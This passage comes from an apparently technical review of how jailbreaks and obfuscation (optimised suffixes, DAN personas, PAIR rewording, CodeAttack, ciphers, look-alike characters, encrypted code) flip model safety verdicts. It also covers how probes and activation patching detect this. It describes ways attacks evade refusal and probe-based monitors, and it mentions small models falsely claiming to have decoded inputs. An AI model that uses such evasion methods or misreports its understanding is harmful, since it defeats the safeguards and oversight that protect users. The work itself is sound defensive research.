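Since the harmful examples came mostly from AdvBench and a similar collection, this harmfulness direction could have picked up the same shallow phrasing as Wang and colleagues' probes. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this concern. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made Qwen2 switch from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer unchanged. A direction that tracked only phrasing would be unlikely to change the model's answer about harm.

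The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The refusal direction had almost no effect when the researchers added it only to the request, so they added it to every token. They also had to word the question differently for different models.

Zhao and colleagues then turned the harmfulness reading into a detector, using averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector still classed as harmful.

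| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Role-play or similar template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

Suffixes, and templates in the two Llama models, seem to change how the evidence of harm is used without erasing it. The evidence is still present, but the model doesn't refuse. Persuasive rewording often lowered the harmfulness reading as well. Part of that drop may be correct, because a request for a hypothetical exercise that emphasizes prevention is arguably less harmful than the original.

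Zhao and colleagues built the detector from plain examples and tested it on requests whose verdicts had flipped, but they included no harmless requests with the same suffixes or templates. A 100% score on templates could therefore mean that the detector flags anything in a template. They did test harmless requests with alarming words, and among those the models had wrongly refused, the detector classified 79% to 100% as harmless. The detector had an advantage over Wang and colleagues' probes on these requests because its harmless examples included other questions from the same collection.

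The detector did badly on unfamiliar data. With Qwen2, it caught between 20% and 51% of the unsafe text in each category of an OpenAI moderation dataset. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of their examples, since they had found that the harmfulness direction differs between types of harm much more than the refusal direction does. After they added a small number of examples from the moderation dataset, the detector caught 83% to 95%. These figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't show whether false alarms also rose. Still, the result suggests that much of the evidence was already present, in directions the original detector didn't cover.

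### What optimised suffixes change

Scherbakov and colleagues used their 1,036 concept directions to compare readings at the last template token with and without optimised suffixes. The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a reward model. In Qwen3 8B, the shift towards complying with ciphered requests was also among the largest.

The shift towards "generating harmful content" may mean that the suffixes strengthened the evidence of danger, or only that the model is about to comply, since this is the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal and compliance represented. Comparing the same harmful prompt with and without a suffix also can't show how much of the shift comes from the odd tokens alone.

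The researchers then pushed each model's activity back against these directions while it answered. They scored how far the answers served the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3's average fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Pushing along random directions lowered it to 0.38, so disturbing the model in any direction could account for about a third of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and random directions had almost no effect. The directions therefore play some part in the suffixes' success, though Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated concept.

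### Three attacks, three patterns

The contrast between suffixes and persuasion suggests that different rewrites flip the verdict in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a sharper contrast. They built harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 plainly harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, at the same two positions Zhao and colleagues used. They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreaks along these directions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27 of 32.

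| Attack | What it does to the request | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Adds an unrestricted persona for the model to play | high | suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewords the request repeatedly until it works | negative | active |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as a coding task | near zero | near zero |

DAN fits rerouting. The evidence of harm is as readable as in a plain harmful request, but it doesn't lead to a refusal.

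PAIR's results are harder to explain. Its prompts produce a lower harmfulness reading than ordinary harmless prompts, perhaps because the rewording makes them resemble educational or safety-minded questions. They also activate the refusal direction, yet the model complies, which conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal. Either the refusal direction doesn't determine whether the model refuses reworded prompts, or the reading picks up something other than refusal. The result for Qwen2.5 7B is also unclear, because the paper describes PAIR's harmfulness reading as moderate to high in one place and negative in another.

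CodeAttack is the strongest candidate for an attack that keeps evidence of danger from forming. Its harmfulness reading stays near zero in every layer of Llama, and in Qwen its prompts also overlap with harmless ones. But the harmless prompts in the comparison were in plain text, not in CodeAttack's code format, so the format itself could be lowering the readings. If it lowered every reading by 0.3, a harmful request that scored 0.3 in plain text would score 0 in code, and a harmless request that scored 0 would score −0.3. The harmful request in code would then score the same as a harmless one in plain text, even though harmful and harmless requests in code would still be 0.3 apart.

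The reading also comes from the last token of a long message, but the evidence might be easier to find at the tokens that spell out the request. The directions come from plainly worded prompts, so the model could represent the same danger along another direction when it appears in code. Chua and colleagues suggest including prompts where the danger appears in code when building the directions.

They also took readings while the model was answering, using new directions built from the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. For DAN and PAIR, the signs of harm and refusal were now both strong, as they were for ordinary harmful answers. The reading for CodeAttack was weaker but still distinct from that for harmless answers.

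Evidence of danger can appear in a model's internal state after the decision to comply. The answer is new text and may state the harmful content more plainly than the request did, so the late appearance doesn't show that the evidence was hidden in the state earlier. A classifier that outputs one word doesn't write an answer that could supply this evidence.

HARC is also the name of a training method based on these results. It trains the model to activate both directions together on harmful prompts and to refuse explicitly. In Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. The contrast was similar in Qwen, where PAIR's rate fell from 75% to 14% and CodeAttack's from 42% to 34%.

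According to Chua and colleagues, the method strengthens an existing harm signal, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. This explanation fits their readings of the model's internal states but isn't independent of them, because the method acts on the same directions that CodeAttack prompts fail to activate. Adding a second kind of safety training lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 6% in Llama, so the model can learn to refuse these prompts. It is still unclear whether the model had to learn a new feature or only to use an existing one.

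### Does the signal fade in late layers?

If a model overwrites the evidence, readings should rise through the early and middle layers and then fall. Hoffend (2025), a student working alone, reported something like this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The experiment used 300 sets of prompts, 60 of them jailbreaks. Each set had a base prompt, a variant meant to be more harmful, and a harmless paraphrase of the base. At each layer the signal was

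signal = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

with distance measured as one minus cosine similarity. For ordinary harmful prompts, the signal grew until around layer 75 and then lost 6% to 13% before the output. For jailbreaks it peaked at layer 66 and lost 51%.

This is weak evidence of overwriting. In Hoffend's example of a jailbreak set, the base prompt already asks how to break into a car, and the variant puts a fake system message before the same question. The distance between them therefore reflects the added message more than any difference in harm. Hoffend acknowledges that unusual formatting alone could produce the pattern and that the experiment had no harmless prompts with the same formatting. Only one of the 300 variants counted as suppressed on Hoffend's index, which compares the signal in early and late layers.

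Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness reading for DAN prompts stayed positive from layer 12 to layer 28, much as it did for plain harmful prompts. Their readings therefore don't show a general collapse in the late layers either. For these prompts at least, the model failed to refuse while the evidence was still readable near the end of the network.

### Readers that fail on new attacks

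A detector based on internal states would need to work on attacks its designers haven't seen. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, the combined-layer probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

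The researchers then trained probes on all but one of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher only for Ministral 8B, which had the least safety training.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features. Their probes might also have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods themselves. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe that identified the method could predict fairly well whether a prompt would succeed. This would not help with methods missing from the probe's training data.

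These failures don't show that the evidence of danger disappears. Every request in the dataset was harmful, so the probes weren't trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They detected whatever determines whether the model complies, which could easily differ between a persona, a cipher and a suffix if obfuscation changes how the evidence is used.

These results all concern attacks aimed at the model's answer. But *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that inputs optimised against a probe can remove the signal the probe detects.

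## Evidence from inputs the model cannot decode

An attacker may be able to keep evidence of danger out of a model's internal state by writing the input in a code the model can't decode, without optimising the input against a probe. If the model can't decode the text, it has little from which to form a danger feature. Researchers can test this explanation by teaching the model the code and reading its internal state again.

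### Teaching a model a cipher

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a test on Llama 3.1 8B with five ciphers that are rare in training data. The researchers trained probes on plain text to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. They then applied the same probes to enciphered messages, once in the original model and once in a copy they had fine-tuned to read the cipher.

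The probes were measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

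AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs. If a cipher lowered every score by the same amount, a probe with a fixed threshold would miss harmful messages, but its AUROC wouldn't change. So as long as the harmless inputs are in the same cipher, a uniform shift, which may have affected the CodeAttack readings, can't explain a low AUROC.

The researchers' own probe scored 61% to 64% in the original model, depending on the cipher. In the fine-tuned copies it scored 97% to 99%, close to the 99.90% it reached on plain text. The paper's headline figure of 98.85% is near the top of that range. Three other kinds of probe gave similar results. These scores do not show that the probe would catch nearly every harmful message in practice. On plain text about chemical weapons, it had an AUROC of 98.7%, but only 82% on a version of that measure restricted to low false-alarm rates.

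The text and the probe stayed the same, and only the model changed. Different explanations for the original model's low scores predict different results after fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Probe before fine-tuning | Probe after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't decode the cipher | low | high |
| The model decodes it but ignores the danger | high | high |
| The model represents the danger in a direction the probe doesn't cover | low | low, unless fine-tuning moves it |
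| The probe reacts only to the tokens of plain text | low | low |

The results fit the first explanation and contradict the second and fourth. The probe also combined activity from all layers, so it had some chance of detecting evidence that formed early and then disappeared. That chance may have been small, because the probe had learned from plain text which layers to rely on.

The third explanation is harder to exclude, since fine-tuning changes more than the model's ability to read. The researchers trained each copy for 1,000 steps on ordinary chat conversations in cipher and worked examples of decoding. This training had no danger labels, so it probably didn't create a new danger feature, but it could have moved an existing one into the direction the probe covers. Testing each copy on the ciphers it hadn't learned would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. If those scores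 stayed near 60%, the improvement would have to come from reading the particular cipher.

Scores of 60% are also slightly better than guessing, but they don't necessarily show that the original model understood anything. A cipher can leave clues such as message length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that length alone separated their harmful and harmless prompts well enough for a probe to beat chance.

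*Trojan-Speak* (2026) found the same change with a different cipher. Probes trained on plain text failed until the model had learned to decode the cipher. Before that, their AUROCs ranged from 27% to 46%, which the paper describes as chance. But an AUROC of 27% means that harmless text outscored harmful text 73% of the time. Unless the sample was very small, something in the undecoded text distinguished the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with danger.

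### Reading the text without tracking the danger

Even when a model can decode an input, its verdict may not depend on the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes, all written in look-alike characters. The models could decode 88% to 98% of this text. Llama 3.1 refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both in look-alike characters.

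Much of this came from the instructions that accompany the encoded text in such attacks. Even with plain requests, the same instructions raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 83%. The instructions had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, for which the characters accounted for the change.

With a second alphabet, Mistral 7B could decode nothing and refused every request. Its behavior was almost the same as Llama's with look-alike characters, although Llama could read the text. Mistral's refusals also show that missing evidence doesn't always lead to a benign verdict, since a model may treat unreadable text as suspicious.

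Zhang and colleagues used a probe on Llama's internal state to test whether the information about harm was lost or present but unused. They withdrew the result after finding that they had tested the probe on its own training items, so the probe could have been detecting individual prompts instead of harm.

Models can also fail to decode a request without revealing the failure. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes small models that claimed to have decoded a Base64 message and then answered a different question. Mistral 7B responded to one hacking request with a recipe for tomato sauce. The study classifies such answers as comprehension failures. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would make the recipe look like evidence that the model had overlooked the danger, although it had never decoded the request.

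### A word assembled letter by letter

Evidence of danger can also form partway through an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request that didn't contain the word "bomb" but required the model to assemble it from separate letters. The model wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only in its next sentence.

The team traced the answer with an attribution graph, which breaks the model's activity into features and estimates how much each contributes to the next token. Before the model started writing, separate features promoted individual pieces of the word, but the graph showed no feature for the whole word. The output probabilities also gave the model roughly a 10% chance of getting the word's ending wrong, which would be surprising if it already represented the complete word.

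The model didn't refuse as soon as it wrote the word. At that point, the two features most likely to represent harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their peaks on a plainly worded request. The model represented the subject and the request for instructions, but apparently hadn't combined them into a request to make a bomb. Features for that combination became strongly active only after the model restated the request in its answer. When the researchers strengthened one of these features as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately.

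Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared this request with one that spelled the word more simply. With the simpler spelling, the model assembled the word internally before answering, and refused. The refusal seems to show that the evidence forms when the decoding is easy enough, but the model also refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb when the word was spelled the same way. It described that question as being about creating explosives. With the harder spelling, it answered the harmless question in full.

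The refusal therefore seems to have depended much more on the word or its unusual spelling than on what the user wanted to do. When Chen and Lindsey traced the refusal back, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent activity that the features don't capture. They present the work as preliminary. Error nodes are also a problem for the original finding, because a concept missing from the graph could still be present in the activity that the features miss.

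### Hidden addresses in code

Researchers can use code to vary how much decoding an input requires. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) placed a network address in each of 336 JavaScript programs and made 12 altered versions of each program. They asked five models, most of them from 2024, whether the code contained an address and what it was.

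Four of the five models found an address every time in the original code and after Base64 encoding, renaming, the addition of dead code or structural obfuscation. Once the address was encrypted, detection fell almost to zero, even though the program included the key and the decryption routine. At one point the paper mentions an exception for Grok-2, but the paper's overall figures don't support this. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet reported an address in about 38.5% of all tests, the rate expected if they found one only in the five unencrypted versions out of 13, and Grok-2's rate was lower.

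The strength of the encryption made little difference. The models failed with AES-256, which is extremely laborious to undo by hand, and with XOR, which takes only a simple calculation for each character. Morales and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and can't reason about what the code does. A narrower explanation is that the models had no room to work through even the XOR calculation, because the researchers told them to reply only with a short structured answer.

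This benchmark's programs were ordinary algorithms, so it tests decoding rather than the detection of danger. A malware classifier might flag an encrypted script because it contains a decryption routine, without recovering the address. Encryption also matters only if it hides something the task requires. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) studied the recovery of meaningful names in obfuscated code. Encrypting the text strings as well as renaming identifiers lowered the scores of two open models by less than one point.

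In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on 634 real malicious scripts. The models had to recover web addresses, file names and similar indicators, and they wrote out an analysis before answering. The researchers sorted the indicators by the work needed to recover them. The table shows the share recovered by Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 480 billion parameters.

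| What recovery requires | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying visible text | 67% | 88% |
| One step of joining or reordering text | 28% | 68% |
| One step of decoding | 17% | 64% |
| Two standard steps | 3% | 55% |
| Three or more standard steps | 0% | 10% |
| Following logic specific to the script | 2% | 14% |

The gap between the two models is widest for indicators that need one or two steps. Three proprietary models did better on script-specific logic, recovering 31% to 46% of those indicators. The best of them recovered up to 92% of the visible indicators, so a large gap remained. The results may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because 383 of the scripts come from a public collection from 2015 to 2017 that could have been in their training data.

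When smaller models couldn't decode an input, they often reported indicators copied from the examples in their instructions. The models that Morales and colleagues tested also produced false addresses, 206 of which were the same private network address. As with the tomato sauce recipe, a confident answer doesn't show that the model decoded anything.

### Decoded correctly, named wrongly

A misleading name can affect a model's output even after the model has worked out what the code does. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 obfuscated programs in which some names contradicted the code. In a physics simulation, for example, the repulsion setting was named "attraction". The model corrected such names when the code was readable, but after obfuscation it kept wrong names in all 13 baseline runs across two programs.

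In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the model's comments nevertheless described the operation correctly. Telling it to check every name against the mathematics didn't remove the wrong names in any of 12 runs, across four versions of the prompt. When it was asked to write a fresh implementation, "attraction" appeared in one of five runs instead of all five, and the wrong names disappeared from the second program.

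The model had the right information, but the task affected whether it used that information to choose names. This looks more like a change in how the evidence was used than a failure to decode it. The evidence is limited because Guzmán Lorenzo worked alone and scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. Keeping the original names may also be a reasonable way to deobfuscate code. A classifier has no such reason to trust a name, though it could still make a similar mistake. Le and colleagues found that misleading names can cause confident wrong answers about code, and they warn that attackers could exploit this by choosing harmless-looking names.

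### Stronger models and written reasoning

An input that one model can't decode may be easy for another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger Claude models could read ciphers that weaker ones couldn't, and that extended reasoning helped further. The differences between models in Kim and colleagues' results also support this. As models improve, obfuscation should less often flip a verdict by preventing the evidence from forming, but a model could still ignore evidence it has decoded.

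A small guard model could become less effective if the assistant learns to decode text that the guard can't. A probe on the assistant avoids this mismatch because it reads the internal state of the model that does the decoding.

The limit on what a single model can decode isn't fixed. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that changing where a model directs its attention improved its reasoning about obfuscated code. The altered models also wrote longer explanations, and in a few cases they did better on the obfuscated code than on the original programs. The models were therefore capable of decoding at least some of the code they had failed on before.

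A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much decoding it can do before it produces the next token. Written reasoning lets it decode further, because it can write down a partial result and continue from there. Evidence of danger may therefore be missing at the end of the input but form a few hundred tokens later, when the decoded command appears in the model's reasoning. A researcher who probes only at the end of the input could wrongly conclude that the evidence never formed.

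The order of a classifier's output therefore matters. A classifier that gives its label first has to decode the input in a single pass, but one that reasons first can still use evidence that forms late. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had already begun to answer when it recognised the request.

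## How interventions tell erasure from rerouting

To find out why a verdict flipped, researchers have to change part of the model's internal activity, not just read it, and see how the margin changes. With a seed and its variant, they can replace activity in one with activity from the other.

### The margin as a sum

Because the residual stream is a running total, researchers can split the margin into what each component added at the final position, plus a term for the token's starting vector. Just before scoring the labels, the model divides the total by a measure of its size, σ:

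margin = (c₁ · u + c₂ · u + … + cₙ · u) / σ

Here cᵢ is the vector that component i added, and u is the direction that favours the malicious label over the benign one. Each term in the sum, divided by σ, is one component's direct contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar formula for a single token's score, and that formula is linear only while σ stays fixed. A head that acts only at earlier positions has no term of its own in the sum.

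A toy circuit can show how the methods work. Let e be the contribution of the attention heads that carry evidence of danger, r the contribution of the MLPs, and −1 the total for everything else:

margin = e + r − 1

In this circuit r covers only the MLPs, whereas in the earlier formula it covered everything except the danger feature.

| Input | e | r | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 5 | 0.7 | 4.7 | malicious |
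| Rerouted variant | 5 | −5 | −1 | benign |
| Erased variant | 0 | 0 | −1 | benign |

The sum alone can't show whether obfuscation erased the evidence or changed how it is used. It nearly could if the components were already labelled, but none of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads are. Nor does the size of a negative term show what caused it. The MLPs might contribute −5 because the text looks odd or because they respond to the evidence itself.

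### Patching in both directions

Activation patching takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on the seed and saves its activity, then runs it on the variant and records the margin. In the third run the input is still the variant, but one component's activity comes from the seed. The result is a share of the original gap:

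recovery = (patched margin − variant margin) / (seed margin − variant margin)

Researchers can also patch the variant's activations into the model's run on the seed and check whether the model still classifies the seed as malicious. The table shows the margin after each patch, with everything else left unchanged.

| Patch | Rerouted variant | Erased variant |
|---|---|---|
| Seed's e into the variant | −1 (0% recovery) | 4 (88%) |
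| Seed's r into the variant | 4.7 (100%) | −0.3 (12%) |
| Variant's e into the seed | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| Variant's r into the seed | −1 | 4 |

Restoring the evidence returns the verdict to malicious only in the erased variant. In the rerouted variant, the evidence is already as strong as in the seed, so replacing it changes nothing. Only the MLP patch restores the malicious verdict there.

Patching from seed to variant tests whether a component's seed activity is sufficient to restore the verdict, while patching from variant to seed tests whether that activity is necessary to maintain it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The two tests agree in the table, but their results can differ.

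Suppose two evidence heads contribute 2.5 each. Restoring one of them in the erased variant gives 2.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so that head is sufficient. Removing it from the seed gives 2.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 2.2, so it isn't necessary. If everything else contributed −4 instead of −1, removing one head from the seed would give −0.8 and restoring one in the variant would give −1.5, so the head would be necessary but not sufficient. Restoring one head at a time could therefore fail to reverse the flip even when missing evidence caused it.

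Restoring an activation late in the network can bring back the answer, but this also doesn't show where the difference began. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back the answer, because that output already depends on what the head copied.

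To help distinguish erasure from rerouting, a patch must leave out some of the activations that determine the margin. Patching the whole final vector always restores the seed's margin, whatever caused the flip. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the same for patching every position of a layer when the two inputs have equal length.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, and it doesn't need a seed. Setting r to zero in the rerouted variant raises the margin from −1 to 4, which shows that the MLPs are the obstacle. In the erased variant, r is already zero, so ablating it doesn't change the margin.

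The result can depend on the replacement value. Suppose e averages 2.5 over a mixed set of scripts. With r frozen, setting the seed's e to zero gives −0.3 and a benign verdict, but setting it to the average gives 2.2 and leaves the verdict malicious. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average only slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for a component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. They pair each input with one of the opposite class and set a component's activity to

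a(λ) = midpoint + λ × (own value − partner's value) / 2

The dose λ is 1 at the component's natural activity, −1 at its partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint between them. If the component's activity e is 5 on a malicious script and 0 on its harmless partner, zero ablation is a dose of −1. If e is −5 on the partner, zero ablation is a dose of 0. Zero ablation can therefore remove very different amounts of the signal in different experiments.

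### When the MLPs react to the evidence

So far e and r have been independent. In a real transformer, later MLPs read what earlier heads have written, so changing e can change r. A simple version is

r = g × e + s

where g is how strongly the MLPs react to the evidence and s is what they take from the rest of the input. With g = 0.14 and s = 0, this gives r = 0.7 for the seed and r = 0 for the erased variant, as before.

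Restoring e in the erased variant now gives a margin of 4 if the researcher freezes the MLPs at the variant's values. If the MLPs recompute their output, r rises to 0.7 and the margin returns to 4.7.

The choice matters more for rerouted variants. Two different circuits can produce e = 5 and r = −5. In one, r = 0.14e − 5.7, so the MLPs react mainly to the surface of the text and outweigh the evidence. In the other, r = 1 − 1.2e, so the evidence itself causes the MLPs to push towards "benign". The table shows what happens when a researcher sets e to zero for some or all of the components that read it.

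| Route that loses the evidence | Outweighed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Direct route only (MLPs frozen) | −6 | −6 |
| Route through the MLPs only | −1.7 | 5 |
| Both routes (MLPs recomputed) | −6.7 | 0 |

With the MLPs frozen, the two circuits look identical, and the evidence seems to support the malicious verdict in both. But when the MLPs are recomputed, removing the evidence makes the script look more malicious in the second circuit. The evidence's overall weight w in the earlier formula is 1 + g, which is 1.14 in the first circuit and −0.2 in the second.

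The third row is an example of path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other routes unchanged. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes. If only certain routes matter, altering all the others should leave the behaviour roughly the same.

Studies differ in what they freeze. The original procedure, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs. In the reversed circuit, removing the evidence this way would raise the margin from −1 to 0. McGrath and colleagues measure a direct effect by freezing everything else, and removing the evidence would then lower the margin from −1 to −6. A report that a head's "direct effect" supports the malicious label means little without a description of what was frozen.

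### Components that compensate

Recomputing everything after an ablation can hide a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, and the general phenomenon is known as self-repair.

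The toy circuit behaves this way if r = 4.2 − 0.7e. The seed still has r = 0.7, but setting e to zero raises r to 4.2, so the margin falls only from 4.7 to 3.2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses an equation that separates the two effects:

change in score ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

In this example, removing the evidence lowers the score by 5, but compensation adds back 3.5, so the net drop is only 1.5. Judging by the net drop alone would badly underestimate the evidence's effect. In such a model, erasing the evidence wouldn't flip the verdict unless the rewrite also prevented the compensation. The paper also found that self-repair for one attention head grew with fine-tuning, which may be a concern for fine-tuned classifiers.

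Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. Some of it came from a change in the final normalisation (σ in the margin formula), which rescales every other contribution.

More recent findings conflict on whether backup attention heads switch on when the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three main heads that write "Mary" changed the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one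 alone.

Gong and colleagues proved that tests of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The researchers therefore removed the main heads first, then looked for components whose removal had a larger effect than it did in the intact model. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

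Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components are active all along. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, then varied the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. Within the natural range of doses, the contribution of a typical downstream component followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. It opposes the main signal in the intact model and opposes it less when that signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

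The two accounts may be compatible. A component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, but contributes 2 when λ = 0. It would look like a dormant backup switching on, even though its response is linear in λ throughout. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

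### Patches that work through dormant pathways

A researcher may want to patch only a danger direction within a component, not the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. In their simplest example, which can stand in for the evidence heads here, three hidden units determine the output:

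e = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The units are (5, 0, 5) for the seed, so e = 5, and (0, 0, 0) for the erased variant. Patching along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ changes the variant's units to (2.5, 2.5, 0), which also gives e = 5 and restores the verdict. But h₃, the only unit that normally carries the evidence to the output, is still zero. The patch uses the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate h₂, which is zero for every natural input.

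Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about two names. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to change which name the model preferred. Patching it reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, with the reduction going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

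Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct explanation. When they apply it to the direction of h₃ in the three-unit example, removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, even though h₃ does carry the signal. They also point out that patching directions in MLP layers changed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find relevant structure.

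The first objection is a good reason not to rely on the test alone. The second is weaker because several components often share a task, and a component that moves the margin halfway to zero matters even if it never flips the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained to produce the desired answer had three times the effect of replacing the entire final state. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, instead of maximising the desired answer, removed most of this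 excess across fourteen models.

By this comparison, the MLP direction's entire 46.7% is excess, since patching the full layer didn't reduce the preference at all. Similarly, if a direction trained to restore the malicious verdict succeeds where patching the whole component fails, its success is poor evidence that obfuscation erased a danger feature in that component.

### States the model never produces

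Patching mixes activity from two inputs, and the result may be a combination that no real input produces. Freezing can create such a combination even in the toy circuit. If r = 0.14e, restoring e = 5 while holding r at 0 produces a pair of values that never occurs naturally.

Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their natural range (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

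A difference between intervened and natural activations doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output if it doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention flips the decision through a unit that is inactive for all natural inputs. They added the average difference between two classes to two inputs, which flipped both decisions. One flip depended entirely on the normally inactive unit, while the other went through a unit that the target class does use. The change in output alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

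As a partial remedy, they trained the patched directions to keep the resulting states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the patches' success rate. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

For obfuscated inputs, patching a whole component from a matched seed is probably safer than zeroing it or adding a large multiple of a danger direction, because each patched value comes from a real input. The combination of patched values with the rest of the activations may still be new, though.

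### Rewrites that change the length

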